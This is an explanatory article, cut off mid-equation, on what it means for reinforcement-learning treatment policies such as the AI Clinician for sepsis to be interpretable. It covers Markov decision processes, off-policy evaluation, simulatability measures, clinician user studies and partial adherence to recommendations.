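# Interpretability requirements for sequential decisions in health care and other high-stakes settings

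## What is a treatment policy, and why is it harder to understand than a single prediction?

A treatment policy is a rule for repeatedly deciding what to do for a patient as the patient's condition changes. A simple example is a ward's insulin chart, which staff use to look up the dose for the patient's blood sugar before each meal. Doctors follow policies whether or not anyone has written them down. Researchers now also compute them from hospital records, mostly with reinforcement learning, a family of methods that learn a policy from experience or records by estimating long-run reward. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, lists attempts in sepsis, mechanical ventilation, anaesthesia, radiotherapy and diabetes, and finds that most of this work has used only retrospective data. Before a computed policy is used on a patient, clinicians, hospitals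 and regulators have to understand it, and the patient may want to as well. Each needs to understand different things, and each of these needs rules out some policies that a designer might otherwise choose.

The standard example is sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Clinicians give intravenous fluids and, when fluids alone cannot maintain blood pressure, vasopressors, drugs that constrict the blood vessels. Patients who reach that stage, called septic shock, have a hospital mortality above 40 per cent, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. Under the traditional policy described in that article, clinicians aim for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, give fluid until it stops helping (usually at least 30 millilitres per kilogram of body weight), and start vasopressors if the shock persists. Doctors still disagree about the right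 balance between the two treatments.

### From a prediction to a policy

Whether a patient has sepsis is a single prediction that somebody can later check. Deciding how much fluid and vasopressor to give now, and again in four hours, requires a policy. Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prediction*, distinguish asking what will happen from asking what should be done. Even a good forecast about treatment does not answer the second question. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes an early study of 3,014 intensive-care patients in which a statistical model used the first 24 hours of data to forecast fluid needs on the second day, with 77.8 per cent accuracy. That forecast does not show whether a different amount of fluid would have kept more of those patients alive.

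A patient's history at a decision point is all the observations and actions up to that moment. Histories grow long, so designers compress them into a state, a summary of the patient's condition and past used to make the decision. An action is one of the choices available at that point, such as a drug dose. A policy gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state or history. Statisticians call a policy a dynamic treatment regime, with one decision rule per stage of care. *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* credits Murphy and Robins with pioneering the search for the best regimes. The reward is the number that the designer wants the policy to maximise over time, such as a score for survival. The value of a state is the total expected reward from that state onward under a given policy.

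The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" refers to the strong assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include any earlier history that affects them.

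Calculating a value would seem to require adding up every possible future. The Bellman equation avoids this by looking one step ahead: the value of a state is the reward expected at the next step plus the discounted value of wherever the patient lands. For a policy $\pi$,

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s')+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\bigr].$$

The outer sum averages over the actions that the policy might give, and the inner sum averages over the states that might follow. The inner sum alone is $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ from then on.

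*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) includes a toy sepsis model small enough to solve by hand. A patient starts in one state with two possible actions. The first leads to survival with probability 0.3 and to an intermediate state with probability 0.7. The second leads to the intermediate state with probability 0.4 and to death with probability 0.6. From the intermediate state, further treatment saves the patient with probability 0.8. If survival earns a reward of 1 and there is no discounting, the intermediate state is worth 0.8. The first action is then worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86 and the second 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the best policy starts with the first action.

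### Building the AI Clinician

The best-known policy of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. Many newer systems use neural networks, but the AI Clinician's construction is simple enough to follow from end to end, and a good deal of later work reuses its set-up.

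The team built the model on 80 per cent of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one Boston teaching hospital. For each patient they used 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results, age and the treatment already received, and divided up to 72 hours of data into four-hour steps. A clustering algorithm grouped similar four-hour records into 750 states, and the team added two end states for death and discharge. They worried that many more states would leave too few patients in each.

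They defined the actions by dividing fluid and vasopressor doses into five levels each, giving 25 combinations. The lowest level was no dose, and the other four were quartiles of the doses that clinicians had given. The reward came only at the end of the record, and was +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if not. They set the discount factor at 0.99, so a reward 18 steps away, the length of a full 72-hour record, counts for about 83 per cent of its full value.

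They filled in the transition table by counting how many patients who received each action in each state moved to each other state. They excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times, to keep the policy from choosing treatments that clinicians hardly ever gave. Then they ran policy iteration, which starts from a random policy, uses the Bellman equation to calculate the value of every state under it, switches each state to the action with the highest $Q$, and repeats until the policy stops changing. The result is a table of 750 rows with one of the 25 actions in each.

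Nobody had treated a patient by that table, so the team had to estimate its value from records of clinicians' choices. In the standard terms, which Matsson (2025) uses in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making*, the behaviour policy is the one that clinicians followed in the recorded data, and the target policy is the new one that somebody proposes or evaluates. Off-policy evaluation estimates the target policy's value from data collected under the behaviour policy. Komorowski and colleagues did this on a second database, of 79,073 admissions at 128 hospitals. On the scale from −100 to +100, they estimated a median value of 84.5 for their policy and 56.9 for the clinicians'. Under their policy, patients would have received vasopressors 30 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent in the recorded data.

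Off-policy estimates have serious weaknesses, and Zhao warns against taking a high score on historical data to mean better care. In a reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), the developers themselves called the system "nowhere near ready" to serve as a medical device.

### Why the sequence matters

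We can add a third opening action to the toy model that saves 60 per cent of patients outright. With good follow-up care, the first action is better because it saves 86 per cent. But if the next shift handles the intermediate state badly and saves only 20 per cent of the patients there, the first action saves only 44 per cent (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44), and the third becomes the right choice. The later decisions change which action is best, even though the patient and the information at the bedside are the same.

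A doctor who asks why a policy recommends this dose now is partly asking about later doses that nobody has given yet. Those doses may not follow the policy, because clinicians accept some recommendations and change, delay or ignore others. The result, as Zhao points out, is a joint policy of human and machine. The estimated value of the AI Clinician's table assumes that clinicians almost always follow it, so it doesn't measure what one recommended dose is worth if the night team goes back to its usual practice.

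Because outcomes are delayed, individual doses are hard to judge even afterwards. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) uses sepsis histories with up to 20 decisions and a single outcome at the end. That outcome is often enough to judge the whole sequence of decisions but not any one of them. Critics of the AI Clinician argued for rewarding faster signals, such as blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues answered that repeated fluid boluses can improve blood pressure and urine output while harming the organs later, and that trials aimed at short-term targets have sometimes ended in worse survival. If they are right, and the trials they cite are fair evidence that they are, a clinician cannot vet a sepsis policy by watching whether vital signs improve over the next hour.

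Earlier treatment also changes what present measurements mean. A normal blood pressure in a patient on a high dose of vasopressor means something different from the same pressure in a patient on none. The state therefore has to include some record of past doses, but a policy can then rely too heavily on that record. Gross trained a policy on a benchmark MDP built from about 17,000 sepsis records, and it reached the best survival probability that the model allows. He then removed the inputs one at a time and measured how the policy's choices changed. The policy depended mostly on previous doses and much less on the patient's condition, so it may have learned little more than to continue the current treatment. This is only one policy on one benchmark, but its survival score did not reveal the dependence on past doses.

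A panel of experts or a later test can usually establish whether a diagnosis was right, but not whether a treatment decision in sepsis was. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, rebuilt the AI Clinician on newer data and picked four real cases where it departed from common practice. One was a 63-year-old woman with low blood pressure who had already received fluid and a vasopressor. The model recommended more fluid and the same vasopressor dose. The clinician who treated her kept the fluid the same and raised the vasopressor. Most of the senior physicians in the study, deciding without the model, made the same choice as the model. Nobody can say who was right, because only one of the two plans was tried, so the easiest way to build trust in a model, counting its mistakes, isn't available.

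Another difficulty is that the data record what clinicians did, and clinicians treat sicker patients more aggressively, often for reasons that never reach the chart. When Gottesman and colleagues applied a standard learning algorithm to sepsis records, the resulting policies tended to give minimal treatment to the very sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm gave aggressive treatment a low estimated value. Almost none had gone untreated, so the data contained little evidence to correct a high estimate for no treatment. Physicians would immediately recognize this as absurd if they could see the rule.

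The AI Clinician's ban on rare actions helps prevent the most basic form of this error. In 513 of its 750 states, more than 5 per cent of the patients in the training data had received the recommended action. In the other 237, 5 per cent or fewer had. Even when an action was common, clinicians may have given it mainly to patients who differed from others in the same state in ways the 48 variables did not capture.

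### Interpretable policies and post-hoc explanations

There are two broad ways to make a policy understandable. An interpretable policy has a rule that people can read and follow, such as a short decision tree. A post-hoc explanation is added afterwards to a policy whose rule people cannot read, and may be a ranking of influential variables or a simpler surrogate model that imitates the policy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) sorts methods by whether they explain a single action, a particular run of decisions, or the whole policy. A one-off prediction involves no run of decisions to explain. In treatment, an explanation of one dose can be clear even when the overall course of treatment is not.

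The AI Clinician shows that avoiding neural networks is not enough to make a policy interpretable. Its rule is a lookup table that anyone can read, but each row is labeled with a cluster in 48 dimensions, which means nothing to a doctor. The developers therefore added a post-hoc explanation by fitting a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict when the policy would give each drug, and ranking the variables by importance. In 2018 they took the sensible-looking ranking as confirmation that the decisions were clinically interpretable. In the 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues agreed with their critics that the method gives no interpretability for an individual patient.

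Sivaraman and colleagues worked at that level, charting the five variables that contributed most to placing a patient in a particular state, or cluster. This is more useful at the bedside, but it only shows why the patient belongs to that cluster, and a doctor is likely to ask why patients in that cluster should get a particular dose. The answer depends on the transition table and on every later decision, and the chart includes neither.

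Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to post-hoc explanation in principle. An explanation that matched the original model everywhere would be equivalent to it and make the original unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and a reader generally can't tell where. Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time and so is wrong in one case out of ten. The problem is worse for a sequence of decisions. If a surrogate had a 90 per cent chance of matching a policy at each of 18 decisions, independently, it would match the whole course of treatment only about 15 per cent of the time. Real errors cluster, so the true figure could be much higher, but a high rate of agreement on single decisions is not enough to show that a surrogate matches the policy over a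 patient's whole treatment.

Rudin goes further, arguing that there is often no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when the data have meaningful variables. The main evidence comes from one-off predictions, such as who will reoffend or which parts of New York's electricity grid will fail. It does not establish the same for policies, where a small simplification at one step changes the states that patients reach at the next. Post-hoc methods can still be useful, and Gross used one to find the policy that relied on old doses. That showed a developer that something was wrong with the policy, which is a more modest use than explaining to a doctor why a particular patient should have more fluid at a particular time.

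## What does it mean for a policy to be interpretable, and can that be measured?

Researchers often call a model interpretable without defining the word. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reviewed how the word is used and concluded that it covers several distinct ideas. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes interpretability as ill-defined. Lipton explains that people ask for interpretability when the number that designers optimise leaves out something that matters in real use. A hospital that thought a policy's estimated value captured everything it cared about would have no reason to look inside the policy. What the number leaves out depends on who is asking, and people can want to understand at least five different things about a treatment policy.

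### Five things to understand about one recommendation

The rebuilt AI Clinician recommended more fluid and the same vasopressor dose for the 63-year-old woman with sepsis and low blood pressure. Assuming the rebuilt policy has the same design as the original, her doctor could ask five questions about it and would have to look in a different place for each answer.

| What the doctor wants to understand | The question about this patient | Where the answer lies |
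|---|---|---|
| Why this action now | Why more fluid and not more vasopressor? | Her state, and the estimated value of each of the 25 actions in it |
| The whole rule | What would the policy recommend for other patients, or for her if her blood pressure were slightly higher? | All 750 rows of the table, and the method that assigns patients to rows |
| What the policy will do next | If her pressure is still low in four hours, will it recommend yet more fluid? | The rule, plus a forecast of the states she may reach |
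| What the policy aims at | Does damage to her kidneys count, or only survival? | The reward, which is +100 or −100 depending on survival at 90 days |
| What evidence supports it | How many similar patients received this treatment, and how did they do? | The hospital records and the off-policy evaluation |

An answer to one of these questions often leaves the others open. Suppose the doctor learns that more fluid has an estimated value of 62 in the woman's state and more vasopressor only 58. That explains today's recommendation, but the doctor still wouldn't know whether a slightly higher blood pressure would have put the woman in another cluster with a different recommendation. A doctor who had memorised all 750 rows would still not know what the policy will recommend in four hours, because that depends on how she responds. Knowing the policy's aim doesn't reveal its method either. The policy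 that Gross examined was built for survival, but it mostly repeated earlier doses. A doctor who knew all of this might still not know whether clinicians had often given the recommended treatment to patients in the woman's row.

Lipton retells a case from work by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, in which a model for predicting death from pneumonia gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. The rule is easy to read and would make a good doctor suspicious, but only someone who knew how the data arose could tell why it is dangerous. The asthma patients had received more aggressive treatment, which was why fewer of them died. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it would withdraw the treatment that had lowered their risk.

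### Working out one action and reading the whole rule

Lipton's most useful term for policies is simulatability, which is how easily a person can work out by hand what a model would do. Strictly, a model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and go through every calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton mainly discusses one-off predictions and sets reinforcement learning aside, but the definition extends easily to policies, where the input is the patient's state and the output is an action.

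Two measures of the effort involved are the work needed to reach a single output and the size of the whole model. For a decision tree, these can differ greatly. A tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question, so a person follows only one path. In a full tree with three levels, a person answers three questions to get an action, while the whole tree contains seven questions and eight endings. With ten levels, a person answers ten questions, but the whole tree has 1,023 questions and 1,024 endings. Each extra level adds one question to the decision and roughly doubles what a person has to read to know the entire rule.

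A small neural network, by contrast, can be short to write down but tedious to work through by hand. With eight inputs, two hidden layers of four units each and four possible actions, it has 76 weights and offsets. These fit on half a page, but every decision uses all of them. Lipton argues on these grounds that no type of model is interpretable in itself, and that a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact network. What counts as a "reasonable" time is subjective, but Lipton points out that the limits of human cognition keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude.

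Even when a policy's weights fit on half a page, the individual numbers mean nothing on their own. They lack what Lipton calls decomposability, which means that each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. A decision tree that splits on whether diastolic blood pressure is over 150 is decomposable, unlike the AI Clinician's table of clusters. Even parts that look meaningful can mislead. Lipton notes that in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

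Lipton also describes algorithmic transparency, which concerns what we can prove about the training method, such as whether it converges to a unique solution. The AI Clinician does fairly well here, since policy iteration on a finite table provably reaches an optimal policy for the estimated model. However, this proof is of little use to the woman's doctor.

Whether a policy is interpretable therefore depends on the person and the job. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim made this point in their 2017 paper, *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* by saying that any evaluation of interpretability holds for a specific set of users, application and definition. The ten-level tree might suit a nurse who has one patient and a minute to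 spare, but it would be a poor choice for a hospital committee that has to approve every recommendation the tree could make.

### Measuring interpretability without people

If interpretability depends on users, the obvious way to measure it is to test them, but user tests are slow and expensive, and a designer comparing thousands of candidate policies can't run one for each. Kohler and colleagues therefore looked for measurements that a computer can make without users, as proxies for the two kinds of simulatability.

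They started with neural networks that other researchers had already trained on 16 standard tasks: eight simple control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari video games. They then distilled each network, which means that they fitted simpler policies to copy its choices. The simpler policies came in four types:

- linear policies, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results
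- decision trees that test one variable at a time
- oblique trees, in which each test combines several variables in a weighted sum
- small neural networks

With several sizes of tree and network, this made 15 kinds of policy. Repeated runs produced about 40,000 policies, roughly 35,000 for the simple control problems and only 400 for the Atari games.

A fair comparison needs one more step. Software libraries run different models in different ways, and a network that uses fast matrix operations may finish sooner than a tree that a person would find far easier. Kohler and colleagues dealt with this by "unfolding" every policy into a plain Python program that spells out each operation and performs them one after another. One of their examples is Mountain Car, a task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley. The state is the car's position $x$ and velocity $v$. Before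 unfolding, the linear policy is a single command that hides all the arithmetic. Afterwards it is three scores, one per action, and the highest wins:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{push left:}\quad & 0.969x-30.830v+0.575\\
\text{do nothing:}\quad & -0.205x+22.592v-0.63\\
\text{push right:}\quad & -0.763x+8.237v+0.054
\end{aligned}$$

For a car at rest at $x=-0.5$, the scores are about 0.09, −0.53 and 0.44, so the policy pushes right, which anyone can check with a calculator.

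Kohler and colleagues then measured the time each program takes to produce one action, as a proxy for the work of calculating an action by hand, and the program's size in bytes, as a proxy for the work of reading the whole rule.

Without unfolding, policies of the same type got almost the same score however many parameters they had, which contradicts an earlier finding that people rate large and small trees differently. Once policies were unfolded, trees scored better than networks on time. This agrees with user studies from 2010 and 2011 in which people found trees easier to understand than models built from equations. On size, networks sometimes scored better than trees with a similar number of parameters, as Lipton had suggested they might.

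No type of policy gave the best balance of score and simplicity on every task. A small network did best on Lunar Lander, where the task is to land a spacecraft gently, and a tree did best on the video game Pong. On Lunar Lander, the policy could be simplified up to a point without lowering its score. None of the simpler policies could solve Seaquest, a game with 180 state variables. Across tasks, the number of state variables was the best predictor of how long a good policy took to run. This is a concern for medicine, where the AI Clinician used 48 variables and a fuller record would offer many more.

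The unfolding step improves on earlier comparisons, and the result that no type of policy always wins is believable. The claim that the two measurements track human understanding is weaker, because nobody in the experiment read a policy. The user studies that agree with the time measurement tested classifiers, which make one-off predictions. The size measurement agrees with Lipton's argument, which is plausible but isn't data. Since the two measurements can rank the same pair of policies in opposite orders, one of them is likely to match almost any earlier opinion.

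A computer also differs from a human reader in that it multiplies 30.830 by a velocity about as easily as it compares two numbers. A tired doctor would find the comparison trivial but might get the multiplication wrong. Measuring a program's size in bytes can even make a policy with clear names look less interpretable, because "mean arterial pressure" is longer than "s[3]". Time and bytes are reasonable measures for ruling out hopeless candidates, such as a tree with a hundred thousand branches, but they can't be used to determine which of two short rules a hospital's staff will understand better.

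### Asking people to predict the action

The direct test of simulatability is to give people a rule and a case and see whether they get the right answer. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) points out that there is no standard way to do this. Earlier researchers had measured how far people's estimates fell from the output of a linear model. The 2020 paper counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output. It also asked how the formula would behave as one variable moved through a range, which tests understanding of the rule more than arithmetic.

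Two recent papers apply the prediction test to policies. Both build on SILVER, a 2025 method by Li, Siddique and Cao that explains a neural policy by dividing the credit for its choices among the inputs and then fitting a simple model. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) extends SILVER to games with many possible actions and tests it on 30 people with prior training in reinforcement learning. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) tests a related method on 50 people. In both studies, participants saw situations from the video game Ms. Pac-Man and a decision tree, and four times had to work out which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded accuracy and response time, then asked for a trust rating from 1 ("I would not rely on this model's decisions at all") to 5.

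The published results give little detail. Qian and Zhao's abstract reports a substantial improvement in human understanding, but their discussion covers only game scores and how often the simple models agreed with the original policy, with no figures for the participants' accuracy, speed or trust. *ReShap* charts its participants' answers, times and ratings but gives no accuracy rate or average rating in the text.

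Even with better reporting, this design could not show that understanding improved, because everyone who took the prediction test used a tree and there was no other type of model for comparison. The two studies also may not be independent. The questions printed in *ReShap* give values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12. These values fit the tree in Qian and Zhao's paper, which splits on those features at thresholds in the thousands, but the tree printed in *ReShap* starts with feature 13 and a threshold of 0.81.

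The task itself is more revealing than the missing numbers, because a person could score perfectly on it without understanding anything about the policy's behaviour. In both papers, a neural network first compresses the game screen into 16 numbers, which the tree uses as its features. In one worked example in *ReShap*, feature 13 is 6.81, which is above 0.81, so the reader goes right. Feature 7 is 0.00, which is below 1.97, so the reader goes left. Feature 11 is 11.71, which is below 20.08, so the reader goes left again and chooses action 7. Following this path requires no knowledge of the game. Qian and colleagues also had a language model put the path into words, and it replied that the agent took action 7 because feature 13 exceeded its threshold while the other two fell below theirs. They acknowledge that the features have no clear meaning, so the policy is simulatable but not decomposable.

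Their Lunar Lander tree shows how much the inputs matter. It has the same structure, but it tests vertical speed and rotation, so a path through it reads as "falling too fast, not rotating much, fire the main engine". Someone who knows a little physics can tell whether that is sensible. However, the printed trees are cut to three levels for readability, while the reported game scores come from the full, unpruned trees. A hospital that approved a three-level summary and installed the full tree would be using a policy it had not approved.

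A separate problem with the trust ratings is that an average can't distinguish people whose confidence is justified from people who were misled into giving a bad policy 5 out of 5. Lipton observes that the decision to hand over control should depend on which cases a model gets right as well as how often it is right. Studies with clinicians can do better by including wrong recommendations and seeing who rejects them.

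### Following a rule and foreseeing its consequences

Games and simulated robots are convenient because a researcher can replay them thousands of times and see the final score, which is impossible with a patient's treatment. Even in games, there is good evidence that understanding each action is different from understanding what the actions lead to.

Qian and colleagues distilled one Lunar Lander policy into a short linear formula that is quick to calculate from eight familiar physical quantities. In their worked example, its output of 2.02 rounds to 2, the code for firing the main engine, which is a sensible choice. But a reader who calculates every action correctly could still fail to foresee that small errors accumulate over a whole flight and the lander crashes, with a score of −258 per cent of the original policy's.

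How often a simpler model chooses the same action as the original policy is no better a guide. For another Lunar Lander policy, a tree matched the original's action in 78 per cent of states, and a logistic regression, a model that turns weighted sums into probabilities, matched it in 73 per cent. The tree earned 46 per cent of the original's score and the logistic regression 198 per cent. The score depends heavily on which states the disagreements fall in.

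The easiest policy to simulate is one that always takes the same action. One of the trained Ms. Pac-Man agents did this, and the tree distilled from it is a single node that always chooses action 8. It would score very well on both time and bytes. A sepsis policy that always continued the current dose would score nearly as well.

Kohler and colleagues recognise part of the difficulty. They also added up calculation time over whole episodes, because people who use a policy have to consult it repeatedly, and found that the trade-offs between simplicity and score stayed the same. But this measures only the total effort of looking things up. Eighteen sepsis decisions with a ten-level tree would take 180 easy questions, and the doctor could answer all of them without forming a view of how the patient's condition was likely to change. Similarly, the best policy in the toy sepsis model fits on two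 lines, but those lines don't show how much the first action depends on good follow-up care.

A test suited to treatment policies would have to cover more than the next action. Researchers could ask the woman's doctor to predict the next three recommendations if her blood pressure stays low and if it recovers, say which change in her readings would alter today's dose, name an outcome that the reward ignores, and judge from the number of similar patients how far to rely on the advice. They could check most of these answers against the policy and the records. A forecast of how she will respond to the treatment would be harder to check, because they could compare it only with a model built from the same records as the policy.

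## What do clinicians, patients and hospitals need to understand about a treatment policy?

The doctor treating the 63-year-old woman with sepsis has to choose a dose within minutes. The woman, or a relative if she is too ill to talk, has to decide whether the treatment fits her goals. A hospital committee has to decide whether staff may use the policy, and for which patients. A researcher who audits practice has to judge whether the policy would improve on what clinicians already do. The doctor's needs are the best studied, largely because Sivaraman and colleagues showed the rebuilt AI Clinician to clinicians who treat sepsis.

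### How 24 clinicians used the AI Clinician

The participants all worked in intensive care at a large academic hospital system in the eastern United States. Fifteen were attending physicians, the most senior doctors on a unit. Six were advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners, and three were fellows, doctors in specialist training. Each spent 20 to 50 minutes on a video call, thinking aloud while deciding how to treat four real patients. They could see each patient's earlier vital signs, laboratory results and treatments. They then chose whether to start or increase fluids, stop or reduce them, or change nothing, and made the same choice for vasopressors.

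In all four cases, the model's advice departed from common practice. The researchers varied the order of the patients, but everyone saw four displays in the same order:

- no AI recommendation
- a recommendation in words
- the words plus a chart of the five variables that did most to place the patient in that state
- the words plus a chart of five possible treatments, ranked by estimated value and coloured by how often clinicians had used them

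Clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the chart of variables than with words alone, but they matched its recommendation on both drugs about 42 per cent of the time whichever display they saw. They made the same choice as the model 33 per cent of the time when no recommendation was shown. Clinicians made only 24 decisions with each display, so the difference is about two decisions. The displays always appeared in the same order, so practice or tiredness could also have affected the results for later ones.

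The 42 per cent figure combines cases with very different rates of agreement. In two of the four cases, most attending physicians who decided without the AI made the same choice as the model, so agreeing with it took no persuasion. The published figures imply that about 24 of the 30 matching decisions came from those two cases. In the other two, where the model departed from the attending physicians' view, only six decisions, roughly one in six, fully matched the model's choice.

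In the recordings, seven clinicians ignored the AI in all 21 of their decisions, usually because they had already made up their minds. Three accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. They accepted three out of nine, mostly when they felt unsure. Two trusted the AI enough to accept at least part of its advice every time. The other twelve negotiated, taking some parts of a recommendation and rejecting, changing or postponing others. The negotiators rated the AI's usefulness at 4.6 out of 7, while everyone else rated it at 2.8. Seniority doesn't seem to explain the differences, since both of the trusting clinicians were attending physicians.

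### What bedside clinicians need to know

Negotiating a doubtful recommendation is sensible, but the AI Clinician's output gives clinicians little help with it. One clinician agreed to start a vasopressor but noticed that the patient had received no fluid, and decided to give some as well. Another accepted both treatments but wanted to start with fluid and add the vasopressor within a couple of hours if the patient didn't improve. To judge these changes, they needed to know how much each drug would help without the other, and whether waiting would harm the patient. The chart of five treatments helps with the first question, but it doesn't compare giving two drugs at once with giving them one after the other.

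Clinicians were comfortable with the model's four-hour steps for stable patients, but several would not commit to a riskier treatment for that long. One described giving fluid and checking an hour or two later whether it had worked. In a follow-up study, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) joined six intensive-care teams on morning rounds and asked 25 fellows to think aloud about four complicated sepsis cases. They found that doctors often give a small amount of fluid partly as a test because, as one put it, "response to treatment is diagnostic information." A doctor who works this way needs to know the present dose and what the policy would recommend next, including which response would call for more fluid and which for a vasopressor.

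The follow-up study also suggests that listing an option can change what doctors consider. One patient had been in intensive care for 52 hours and may have been overloaded with fluid. Of the 19 fellows whose AI display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid, 12 considered giving them and nine did. Only one of the six fellows who saw no AI considered them. These numbers are small. Nobody knows which choice was better, so listing alternatives could lead doctors to a bad option as easily as a good one.

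Doses have to look like something a doctor would order. The AI Clinician's third level of fluid was 75 millilitres over four hours, which one clinician in the 2023 study compared to "sprinkling water on her". Guidelines usually recommend about 2,100 millilitres for a 70-kilogram patient in the first stage of treatment. The small doses came from how the designers had grouped the recorded amounts, but to a clinician they suggested that the model didn't understand the treatment. When the doses were realistic, one doctor who agreed with the overall plan was glad to let the AI set the exact quantity.

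Eleven of the 24 clinicians said they would examine the patient next. They might use ultrasound, or raise the patient's legs, which sends blood towards the heart and briefly mimics the effect of giving fluid. Neither the model nor the study participants had this information, so at a real bedside the clinicians would have had more grounds for disagreeing with the model. A policy can also leave out a unit's priorities. In a neurological unit that Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues visited, protecting the brain sometimes took precedence over the blood-pressure target in sepsis protocols. Clinicians therefore need to know what a policy leaves out and which bedside findings should overrule it.

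Eight participants in the 2023 study expected the AI to follow the sepsis guidelines, and found it less credible when it didn't. One said that her team never went straight to vasopressors. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that some evidence favours starting vasopressors early, so the model may have been right. It may equally have picked up a quirk of the data, and clinicians couldn't tell which from the screen. The chart of variables sometimes made this worse. One doctor, unable to see why a low level of urea in the blood would favour fluids over vasopressors, rejected the recommendation. The objection was reasonable, because the chart showed only how the model had classified the patient.

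Clinicians are less interested in advice on steps that a protocol already settles. The teams in the follow-up study wanted help with how much fluid to give later on and how to withdraw treatments as a patient recovered. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, found the same tendency when they took five clinicians through a sepsis scenario. They also surveyed 57 intensive-care and emergency clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, of whom 75 per cent said they would trust AI for a stable patient and 44 per cent for a critically ill one. If these answers hold up in practice, clinicians have the least trust in AI for the kind of case in which they most want help.

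### Evidence that the policy works

Several clinicians in the 2023 study said that their trust would depend mainly on what they had read before using the system. The most common request was for a randomised trial. One doctor proposed instead that the AI should match the doctor's own past decisions 95 per cent of the time. Meeting that standard would make the AI convenient, but it couldn't show that patients did better. When Darla and colleagues showed 11 clinicians mock alerts, seven preferred the version with a fuller explanation and a link to the study behind it.

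Clinicians may not need to understand how a policy works if a trial shows that it saves lives. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and found no consensus. Opponents of requiring explainability note that doctors prescribe metformin and many antidepressants without fully knowing how they work, because testing has shown that they are effective. Supporters reply that the results of a drug trial usually hold in other hospitals, whereas a model can perform much worse in another hospital in the same city. I think this reply is stronger for treatment policies, because a trial of a policy also tests the staff who decide when to follow it.

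Sivaraman and colleagues note that a trial of the AI can't be convincing unless clinicians follow its advice, which they won't do without a convincing trial. Negotiation also complicates such a trial, because investigators would have to decide whether a clinician who gave the fluid but postponed the vasopressor had followed the advice.

### Why partial acceptance matters

The rebuilt policy has an estimated value of 83.8 on the scale from −100 to +100 if clinicians follow it, but most people in the study did not.

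Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, worked out what can happen when people follow a policy only some of the time. They suppose that at each decision a clinician follows the recommended policy $\pi_{\text{alg}}$ with probability $\theta$ and otherwise returns to usual practice, $\pi_{\text{base}}$. The policy that patients actually receive is then

$$\pi_{\text{eff}}=\theta\,\pi_{\text{alg}}+(1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{base}}.$$

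When clinicians follow a recommended policy only some of the time, the resulting mixture can be worth less than either the recommended policy or their usual practice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give a small example. The recommended policy starts an unfamiliar treatment that brings a small early benefit. The patient then does well with the right follow-up, but the clinicians' usual follow-up leads to a bad outcome. Usual practice avoids the unfamiliar treatment. With a discount factor of 0.5, usual practice is worth 0.50 and the recommended policy, fully followed, is worth 0.55. If clinicians follow the recommended policy half the time, the value falls to 0.275. They would have to follow it more than 95 per cent of the time to do better than usual practice.

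Deviating from the policy can also help. In a second version of the example, the clinicians' usual follow-up is better than the recommended one, and following the policy half the time is worth 0.775, more than either policy alone. A hospital therefore can't assume that overriding the policy will harm patients or that it will protect them.

Designers can allow for deviations when they calculate the policy. The value of a state becomes a weighted average of the best action and usual practice:

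$$V(s)=\theta\max_a Q(s,a)+(1-\theta)\sum_a \pi_{\text{base}}(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a),$$

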